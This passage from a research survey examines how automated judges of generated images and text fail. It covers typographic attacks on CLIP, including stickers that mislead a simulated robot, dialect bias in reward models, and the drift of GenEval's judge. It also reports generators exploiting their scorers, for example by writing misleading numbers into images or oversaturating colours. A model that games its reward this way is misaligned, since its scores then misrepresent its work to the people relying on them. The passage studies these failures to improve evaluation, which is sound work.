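Training data mattered far more. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one CLIP architecture trained on ten datasets, and accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 68 to 92 percent. The copy trained on one large unfiltered collection reached 88.7 percent. Accuracy fell to 71.2 percent for a copy trained only on the image-caption pairs in that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly. Copies trained on data filtered for overlap with a standard list of object classes reached 91 or 92 percent, so discarding data cannot by itself explain the drop. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the CLIP filter passed on CLIP's vulnerability. If they are right, using a frozen scorer to filter another model's training data can transmit a flaw without any reward training. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model per filter.

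SigLIP, a 2023 successor to CLIP with a different training objective, averaged 75.8 percent against CLIP's 69.0 percent when both were trained on the same data. Attaching a large language model to the image network can also help. The LLaVA chatbots all use the OpenAI network in the second row of the table, yet the version with 34 billion parameters reached 84.9 percent, while the version with 13 billion reached only 58.0 percent. Replacing the image network with a more robust one did not make LLaVA more robust, so a developer can't predict a judge's behaviour from its image network alone.

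Misleading text in images still causes errors in 2026. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions about such images. Accuracy ranged from 44 to 70 percent, though some of the errors would have occurred without the text. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, consider the vulnerability unsolved in both CLIP and SigLIP. They built a frozen CLIP into a simulated household robot and placed stickers with the target object's name around the rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8 percent of 59 test runs, and in some runs the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

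In these tests the written word contradicts the picture. An image generator in training would instead gain from words that match the prompt and make up for a poor picture. Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025), in *TikZero*, provide some evidence that such words raise the score. They compared six models that draw scientific figures from captions, using a CLIPScore computed with SigLIP, and then recomputed the scores with the text in the figures hidden. The scores fell by between 22 and 66 percent. The model with the highest original score dropped from 15.8 to 8.0, behind a version of TikZero that dropped from 10.6 to 8.2. Labels are a legitimate part of a scientific figure, so not all of this credit was a mistake, but copying words from the caption raised scores enough to change which model ranked first.

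### How the text reaches the image embedding

Most recent versions of CLIP cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. An additional list, the *class token*, gathers information from the patches and becomes the embedding of the whole image. *Attention heads*, small components in every layer of the network, determine which patches contribute to the class token.

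In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced written words through this process. After each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify either the object or the written word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply, until the classifier identified the word more than 99 percent of the time. A few attention heads in the second half put an unusually large share of their attention on patches containing text.

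To test whether these heads caused the errors, the researchers blocked their contributions to the class token, affecting at most 10.1 percent of the heads in any model. Accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 12 to 17 points across five model sizes, while accuracy on ordinary photographs of 100 object classes changed by less than one point. As the heads' attention to the patches decreased, the written word determined the answer less often. This is good evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism without changing the image.

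In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They decomposed each head's output into simpler features and looked at which images activated them. In some heads, the features responded to images that had nothing in common except visible writing. Suppressing those heads raised average accuracy from 45.6 to 82.4 percent on one benchmark and from 55.1 to 69.9 percent on RTA-100, but lowered it by one point on clean images.

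The account is incomplete. Some heads fit neither the text group nor the object group, and Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) got their best results in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* by suppressing features in the middle layers. Errors remain after each of these interventions, and a scorer that can't recognise writing would be unreliable when a prompt asks for a shop sign.

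### Word order and relations

CLIP also has trouble distinguishing captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". *Winoground* (2022) tests this with 400 sets, each containing two images and two captions. A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image test if it picks the right image for both captions. A model that scored at random would pass each test 25 percent of the time. The image test is closer to reward training, where the prompt stays fixed and the scorer compares pictures.

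CLIP did worse on the image test. On a small subset in which both pictures come from the same series, people passed the text test 95.7 percent of the time and the image test 91.3 percent of the time, while CLIP passed the text test 8.7 percent of the time and never passed the image test. A scorer that ignores word order would be expected to score below chance, because it would give the same picture the higher score under both captions. On another subset, of symbolic images, CLIP passed the image test 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for people.

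Some failures on Winoground have causes other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 percent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 percent had unusual wording. Even people passed the text test only 59 percent of the time on a subset that depends on pragmatics.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued more broadly that models like CLIP treat a caption as a "bag of words", and built the ARO benchmark to test this. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) shows that GPT-2, a 2019 language model that never saw the images, found ARO's correctly ordered caption 97 to 98 percent of the time, because the scrambled captions were less natural English. A high score on ARO therefore doesn't show that a model connects the words to the picture. Low scores are still informative, since word order alone was enough to find the answer.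 Six image-text encoders averaged 31 to 38 percent on the same ordering tests, and 49.9 percent on questions about relations, where guessing between two captions gives 50 percent.

SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, largely removes this shortcut. GPT-2 scored only 44.4 percent without the images, while the six encoders averaged 81.4 percent. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested 13 versions of CLIP on SugarCrepe's 7,511 caption pairs and found that versions better at classifying ordinary photographs also tended to score higher on the pairs, with a correlation of 0.67. General progress in encoders has therefore helped with composition, whereas encoder size made no difference to typographic attacks. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) improved SigLIP further by retraining it on ordinary captions, though the paper warns that models can also use shortcuts to do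 well on SugarCrepe.

The hardest cases are still those in which both captions contain the same words. *BindCLIP* (2026) attributes this to CLIP's use of a single embedding for a whole image or caption. The embedding records which things are present better than which description belongs to which thing. CLIP's weak text network may also contribute. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that it does worse on tests of language understanding than BERT and RoBERTa, which developers often use to build toxicity classifiers. Counting is less well covered, as none of SugarCrepe's seven categories is devoted to number.

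Tong and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP cannot tell apart. In reward training, the two pictures in a pair would get nearly the same score for any prompt. Because CLIP is also insensitive to word order, it can give a picture with the right things in the wrong arrangement nearly the same score as a correct one. These errors produce ties more than overestimates, so the theory predicts that a model trained on these scores will inherit CLIP's blind spots and hit a capability ceiling.

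### Dialect and identity in text scorers

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, so they also learn any prejudice in the labels. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that tweets in African American English were more likely to be marked as offensive (cited in Mire, Aysola and colleagues, *Rejected Dialects*, 2025). Annotators who lack the social context can mistake ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness, and a classifier trained on their labels will repeat the mistake. Classifiers also tend to give harmless sentences higher toxicity scores when the sentences mention a minority identity, because words for these identities are common in abusive comments.

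Mire and colleagues looked for dialect bias in 17 language reward models, which learn from people's choices between chatbot answers. They took 1,843 prompts from an existing benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers to African American English using fixed rules for grammar and spelling. If the conversion preserves meaning, the better answer should stay better.

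All 17 reward models became less accurate when the text was converted from mainstream English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but after the conversion, which dropped the verb "is" from the question, it scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

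The reward models also scored the converted answers lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large gap. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models still scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the prompt's dialect.

It's unclear how much of this reflects prejudice against the dialect, because the converted text may simply have looked odd. Speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear difference. This test isn't decisive either, because most of the texts were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The loss of accuracy is more consistent,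 but that finding also rests on converted text.

Training could act on a dialect penalty more easily than on a typographic error. A language model that writes both dialects can raise its score just by using the penalised one less, without finding a rare exploit. Finding out whether detoxified models have changed in this way requires training experiments.

### From an audit to a training run

An audit can show that an error exists, how common it is on the test examples and sometimes what causes it, but rarely whether a given policy could exploit it. For example, an image generator that can't draw legible letters can't exploit CLIP's sensitivity to writing. One generator did learn to write words that misled its scorer, but that finding came from a training run.

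Audits also rarely measure how much extra reward an error would bring. SCAM records only which of two labels the model picks, so GPT-4o's error rate of about 3 percent on handwritten notes doesn't show that it would be safe to use as a reward.

Passing an audit is limited evidence that a scorer is reliable, because researchers can test only for errors they have thought of. A policy trained against the scorer may produce outputs that no benchmark contains.

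## Human re-grading: how a fixed judge ages as generators improve

Unlike an audit, which uses ready-made examples, re-grading uses images that generators produce. People judge images that an automatic judge has already scored, and researchers compare the two sets of verdicts. Repeating this with older and newer generators shows whether a judge that was accurate at its release stays accurate. The most complete such record is for GenEval, the detector-based test of image generators.

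### How the GenEval judge works

GenEval consists of 553 short prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of three apples". They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. All the objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a 2014 collection of annotated everyday photographs. The judge checks each image in up to four steps:

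1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO photographs, finds the objects and outlines them. The judge keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts it raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to report surplus boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind.
2. If the prompt gives a number, a program compares it with the number of boxes.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the program crops the object, paints the background grey and passes the crop to CLIP, which picks the best match from a list of colours.
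4. If the prompt gives a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them.

An image passes only if every check succeeds, and a generator's score is its pass rate averaged over the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the judge on 1,200 images, a third from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from another generator of the time, and a third from existing images on the web. The judge agreed with people on 83 percent, while two people agreed with each other on 88 percent. The judge's agreement rose to 91 percent on the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same answer. CLIPScore reached 80 percent overall and did 22 points worse on counting. The researchers already noted that the detector struggled with clip art and could merge overlapping objects of the same kind.

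### The 2025 re-grading

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generated one image for every prompt. Six also generated a second set from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, which developers now often use. Three people graded each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority answer counted. They judged whether the image matched the prompt separately from whether the objects were well formed, so a dog with two faces still counted as a dog.

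These are the results for the original prompts. The last column follows from the other two.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Correct images rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 10% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 14% |
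| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 10% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 19% |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement *benchmark drift*. It is large enough to change the ranking. People ranked Gemini first, but it scored below Qwen-Image and Bagel on GenEval. Developers often claim a lead of 2 or 3 points on GenEval for new generators, which is much less than the judge's error.

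The 19 percent for Gemini is a minimum. Of every 100 images, people accepted about 93 and the judge about 75. Even if all 75 were among the 93, the judge rejected about 18 correct images, or 19 percent of the correct ones. If it also accepted some of the 7 wrong images, it rejected more correct ones, up to 26 percent. At least 18 of the roughly 25 images the judge rejected were correct, so most of its rejections for this generator were mistakes.

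With the longer prompts, people accepted 94.8 to 96.7 percent of the images from the four newest generators, while GenEval's scores ranged from 79.6 to 87.2. At that level of human acceptance, differences in GenEval score mostly reflect how well the judge recognises each generator's images.

### Why correct pictures fail

Kamath and colleagues attribute the errors to the detector's training photographs, which come from COCO. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector accepted Stable Diffusion 2.1's picture of a dining table, but labelled the table in Bagel's picture a bench and reported no dining table. For the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew the scene correctly, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes appear in bathrooms or hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds.

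*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for detector-based judges in general, which it finds unreliable on artistic styles that are rare or absent in the detector's training data. The explanation is convincing for these examples, but neither team tried replacing only the detector, so nobody knows what share of the errors it accounts for. The position rule also causes errors. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the two bounding boxes overlap too much.

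*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that generates an image, checks it, and then edits or redraws it until it seems to match the prompt. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's images. In the paper's audit, GPT-5.5, a language model, judged 190 of these (84 percent) to be correct. The share was 89 percent for position, 85 percent for counting and 71 percent for single colours. On the two simplest tasks, drawing one object or two, GPT-5.5 judged all 19 rejected images to be correct, including one whose prompt asked only for a backpack.

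GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient. It also checked only rejected images, so the 84 percent is not the share of correct images that GenEval rejects. The scores by task imply about 2,200 images in total. If GPT-5.5 was right, GenEval rejected at least 9 percent of the correct ones. That is less than for Gemini, perhaps because EPIC keeps only images that satisfy its own detector.

### What these errors would do to a policy in training

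Suppose the reward is GenEval's verdict and a policy draws eight correct pictures of a dining table. The judge rejects two because the tables are in unusual settings. Under GRPO, the six accepted pictures each get an advantage of about 0.6, and the two rejected ones about −1.7. The update makes the policy more likely to draw tables as they appear in COCO photos, which has nothing to do with whether the pictures are correct. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, as in the cat example.

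The judge therefore imposes a capability ceiling and also biases the reward. If it kept rejecting 19 percent of correct images in Gemini's style, a policy that drew in that style and got every prompt right would score no more than about 81 percent. After that, the policy could raise its reward only by making images that the detector recognises more easily. This is one possible explanation for the GenEval score of 95 percent that Flow-GRPO reached by training on such rewards.

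Re-grading can't confirm it, because developers mostly did not train these eight generators against GenEval's judge. The generators also differ in size, data and method, so the table can't replace measuring one policy before and after training. The errors it records are also accidental. The judge wrongly accepted at most 7 of every 100 Gemini images, but a low error rate offers little protection once training against the judge begins.

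### Newer judges drift too

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that combine between 3 and 10 elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Human raters found that the best generator got everything right on only 35.8 percent of them. GenEval 2 replaces the detector with vision-language models that answer questions about the image.

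VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question about each element and averages the probabilities of the right answers. For strict grading it uses the geometric mean, so one clear failure pulls the score down sharply. An image of the bicycles and cows with both counts wrong scored 0.71 with the ordinary average and 0.01 with the geometric mean.

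The team ran both methods with three generations of the Qwen vision-language model and measured how often a correct image outscored an incorrect one. With Qwen2-VL (August 2024), the rate was 87.0 percent for VQAScore and 93.0 percent for Soft-TIFA. With Qwen3-VL (September 2025), the rates were 92.4 and 94.5 percent. VQAScore did well on generators older than its Qwen model and progressively worse on later ones.

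The decline in these figures followed each judge's own release date. Better generators make subtler mistakes, which could also lower the figures, but that alone should cause errors in all the judges at the same generators. Soft-TIFA declined less, possibly because simple questions about single elements are less sensitive to how the picture looks. Kamath and colleagues expect that it may also drift over a longer period. Qwen3-VL came out too late for this test to show much about how it will age.

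Soft-TIFA also has errors that would matter in a reward. It gave Gemini's images an average of 44.6 under strict grading, while people found 31.0 percent of them fully correct. Some of that difference comes from partial credit, but a model trained on the score could exploit overestimates of this size. Soft-TIFA was far too strict on actions such as "chasing", where it averaged 31.4 and people averaged 65.0.

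Updating the detector doesn't eliminate wrong rejections either. EPIC's own checker uses SAM 3, a much newer detector, and a recent version of SigLIP. Mun and colleagues had another language model review 1,000 of the checker's decisions. In that review, about 92 percent of the requirements the checker marked as satisfied were satisfied, but it recognised only 62 percent of all satisfied requirements, and only 37 percent of those involving actions. Its designers deliberately made it count doubtful cases as unmet.

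### When a better generator makes a judge look worse

The gap between a judge's scores and people's can grow without the judge becoming less accurate. In an average score, wrongly accepted images partly cancel wrongly rejected ones. More than half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were wrong, so the judge had many chances to accept one by mistake, whereas only 7 percent of Gemini's were wrong. A judge that always rejected 20 percent of correct images and accepted 19 percent of wrong ones would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 45 and Gemini about 76, almost exactly their GenEval scores.

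GenEval's error rates are not constant. If they were, Qwen-Image would have scored about 75, but it scored 81.4. Still, if the 83 percent agreement at release held for Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, the judge was already rejecting about 17 percent of the correct ones, or 8 percent if we use the 91 percent agreement on unanimous cases. Both figures are below Gemini's minimum of 19 percent, so the judge has probably aged, though by less than the change in the gap suggests.

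Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, prove a stronger result for tasks where success depends on two conditions and a separate verifier checks each. Suppose a team monitors one of these verifiers by measuring how well its scores separate overall successes from overall failures among the policy's latest outputs. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, with ties counting as half. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already meet the verifier's own condition. For a verifier that never makes a mistake,

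$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

As the policy learns to meet the condition, $q$ approaches 1 and the AUC of a perfect verifier falls towards 0.5, the same as guessing. In one of the paper's tests, answers to school mathematics problems had to be both correct and boxed. Training raised the success rate from 30 to 65 percent. It also raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, because nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in proper boxes. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 for a perfect box checker and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the learned one, although the learned checker still ranked successes above unboxed answers 99.5 percent of the time.

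A team that trusted this measure might retrain a verifier that didn't need it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the consequences with language models that design programs for processing heart recordings. Their verifier judged almost perfectly whether a design was valid and stayed within limits on delay, processor use and memory. Retraining it on the policy's latest outputs, labelled by overall success, cut its AUC on that same check from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91 across the four set-ups. When the retrained verifier helped choose among 16 candidate designs, violations of the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

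Labelling the new outputs correctly for the condition the verifier checks was not always enough. In one set-up the AUC still fell to 0.77, because the improved policy's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of outputs from the older policy, including its failures, kept the AUC at about 1.00 throughout. The verifiers were small and the tests included no image generators, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a detector or a vision-language judge. The same problem could still arise if someone retrained GenEval's detector only on pictures from the newest generators, because few of those pictures would be missing the requested object.

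### A judge that changed without notice

Jigsaw, by contrast, kept retraining Perspective API. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used the API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 text openings that it had originally scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number of openings scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way.

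The change affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had been running for about six months when the researchers rescored its stored outputs. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the same outputs. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent on the same text. Anyone who had compared a new method with UDDIA's published figure could have mistaken the change in the classifier for an improvement in the model.

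Rescoring shows that the classifier changed, but not whether it became more accurate, since nobody asked people to grade the texts again. To at least detect such changes, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops the idea into a statistical test, using a fixed set of items with human labels. If the judge's scores on those items move, the judge must have changed, because the items and labels haven't. This check can't detect the ageing of GenEval, because a frozen judge always gives the same scores to the same pictures. Its errors on new pictures become visible only when people grade those pictures.

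Neither kind of check will be possible once Perspective closes at the end of the year. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, note that nobody will be able to reproduce or verify its scores after it closes. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying how the classifier behaved, but the archive can't be used to score the output of a new language model.

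## Training image generators against CLIP-based and human-preference scores

A judge's mistakes affect what the generator produces when the judge is used in training, but not when people re-grade images. Experiments with CLIP and the scorers built on it have produced clear cases of generators exploiting these mistakes, clear cases of generators inheriting them, and several cases that mix the two.

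### Higher scores for an unchanged picture

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) used CLIP to steer BigGAN, an older generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. It kept BigGAN's weights fixed and adjusted the numbers in small steps, following the gradient of the CLIP score for a given text. One test began with a picture of a dog and the text "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, in slightly different colours.

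The researchers also altered a natural photograph directly, changing each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raised its CLIP score. The result looked the same as the original but scored much higher.

AugCLIP makes CLIP harder to fool by averaging its score over random copies of the picture that have been shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. A pattern of pixels can falsely raise the average only if it fools CLIP in most of the copies, which is much harder than fooling it once. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after these changes, and CLIP's training images already varied in similar ways, so averaging should lose little information.

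Starting from the same dog, optimising AugCLIP soon produced a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose about as much as it had when the image remained a dog. The false solution therefore had no real advantage in reward, but it was closer to the starting point. The formula for the optimal policy compares only rewards and starting probabilities, so it does not account for failures in which the search settles on an exploit because it reaches that exploit first.

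This is a nearly pure case of adversarial exploitation, since the score rose without any improvement in the picture. It happened even though the search was limited to images BigGAN can generate. But the evidence is only a few examples, and both tests used gradients passed back through CLIP. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to find such a precise pattern of pixels by chance.

### Written numbers instead of animals

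Reinforcement learning can find cruder exploits. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method for training image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. DDPO treats each step as a decision and reinforces the steps that led to high-scoring pictures. The researchers used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4.

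For one reward, the vision-language model LLaVA wrote a short description of the picture, and a similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The generator had never drawn that scene successfully before training, so training on that prompt alone would have taught it almost nothing. It improved because what it learned from easier prompts carried over.

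For prompts that asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to write on the picture instead of drawing the right number. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". This is exploitation, because LLaVA gave a higher reward for the writing even though the count was still wrong. Audits have measured the same weakness to typographic attacks in CLIP. The letters didn't need to be properly legible, so a generator that spells badly can still exploit a scorer that recognises text. Black and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

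In the same experiments, nearly all the pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes became more like cartoons, a change that is harder to classify. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Most existing pictures of animals doing such things may be cartoons, so the style may have come from the generator's original training data. Or LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, in which case the generator was adapting to a bias in the scorer. Comparing the rewards for a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene would help to separate these explanations.

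With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, the generator changed from producing naturalistic images of animals to producing artistic drawings. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and most of the highest-rated images were artworks. It may well have reproduced the raters' taste correctly. But the prompts named only an animal, and the predictor doesn't take the prompt into account, so its score could not reflect whether the user wanted a drawing.

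Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They picked the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate, so their sample images show what the method achieves when a person decides when to stop. In a smaller experiment, they trained on ImageReward, a human-preference scorer, and checked the results with the aesthetic predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries.

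### Four rewards and a shared defect

Hong and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the version of CLIP trained further on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, the object detector
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
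- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Across eight automatic measures tracked during training, each run improved mainly on its own reward and closely related measures. The detector and ORM runs got worse on human preference, aesthetics and image quality. The HPS run improved on HPS and aesthetics but got worse at drawing the right objects in the right arrangement, and its measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three broader measures that no run trained on, including VQAScore, did not improve consistently under any reward.

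Training on HPS led to images with vivid, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, and adding the detector did not remove these effects. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. All four runs also produced deformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

A drop on another automatic measure isn't proof of harm, because that measure has biases too. For example, HPS and the aesthetic predictor both reward colourful pictures, so a generator that learns to draw plain scenes will lose points on both. Results are more favourable on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images. Its overall score is 70 percent agreement with the prompt, 20 percent realism and 10 percent aesthetics. The smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, improved overall under all four rewards. The larger one, with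 7 billion, fell from 0.469 to 0.451 under HPS and stayed at 0.469 under the detector. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a model to end below its starting point, and on WISE only the larger model's HPS run did.

Hong and colleagues tested scorers on the 202 pairs of clean and deformed pictures to find out why the deformities persisted. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

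| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Deformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
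| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Scorers with similar accuracies failed in different ways. Grounding DINO seldom scored the two pictures differently but was usually right when it did. HPS always scored them differently, but its 108 correct choices are about as many as expected by chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA tended to score the deformed pictures higher, so training against them might encourage deformities, but none of the four runs used either as a reward.

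Hong and colleagues' data are better explained by the generator inheriting the deformities than by their own account, in which it exploits a loophole. In the pair test, none of the three scorers used in training systematically rewarded deformed pictures. But the test used ready-made pairs, so it can't rule out that training led to deformities that HPS overrates.

Measurements before and after training also show that the deformities mostly stayed as they were while the rewards rose. Hong and colleagues report in their supplement that the smaller model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards on EvalAlign, a benchmark that includes a score for how faithful images are to reality.

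The team then added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Its reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The researchers kept the model's weights frozen and used about 200 example images to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward's 80 percent accuracy in the table may be somewhat inflated, because the examples were of the same kind as the test pairs.

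With ArtifactReward added, the smaller model's EvalAlign scores rose to between 0.876 and 0.930. Realism on WISE also improved in every run:

| Reward | Realism, 1 billion | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7 billion | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
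| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

This is good evidence that the original scorers were the obstacle, because the generator drew more realistic pictures once the reward distinguished them from less realistic ones. Similarly, in the Japanese speech experiment, readings improved once the transcript showed them.

The oversaturated colours, by contrast, look like exploitation, because HPS rewards them, they became more common in training, and the larger model's realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. ArtifactReward also reduced the oversaturation. For the smaller model trained on HPS, the WISE aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues consider an expected side effect of less exaggerated colour.

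The size of the benefit depends on the judge. On LLM4LLM, a benchmark with two fine-tuned judges, the smaller model's combined score under HPS rose only from 0.931 to 0.955, and the larger model trained on HPS and the detector didn't improve. All these judges are models, and some may miss the same flaws as ArtifactReward. Human ratings of the same pictures would provide stronger evidence.

### Preference scores and loss of variety

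A generator can also raise its score by making its pictures more alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this with Flux.1-dev and HPS version 2.1 in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. They then compared the original generator with versions trained by several methods, including DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which adapt GRPO to image generators, and their own method, D²-Align.

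| Measure | Before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, the reward | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 | 0.323 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
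| Variety of brightness, contrast and colour | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

The two standard methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, raised HPS the most but reduced variety on every measure. Generators trained with them drew nearly the same face for different descriptions and used a bright, uniform look even when the prompt asked for low-key lighting or black and white. GenEval's detector has trouble with unfamiliar styles, so detector errors may account for part of the drop in GenEval scores. Twenty human evaluators also noticed the loss of variety when they chose which of five models best produced the variety requested. For lighting and colour, they chose the untrained generator 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent.

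Some of this comes from the generator exploiting HPS's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, the generator responded to a prompt for a minimalist image with an oily, over-rendered one that HPS rated highly and people rated poorly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes similar biases in preference scorers towards bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. It shows an image optimised for HPSv3, a later version of HPS, that scores well but violates its prompt.

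The rest of the sameness seems to arise because HPS scores one picture at a time, so it gives no penalty when a hundred good portraits share a face. But Chen and colleagues' prompts ask for particular features, so a scorer that checked those features reliably would have discouraged some of the sameness. Similarly, generators of three-dimensional objects sometimes put a front-facing face on several sides of an object, which Wang and colleagues attribute to scorers that assess only flat images.

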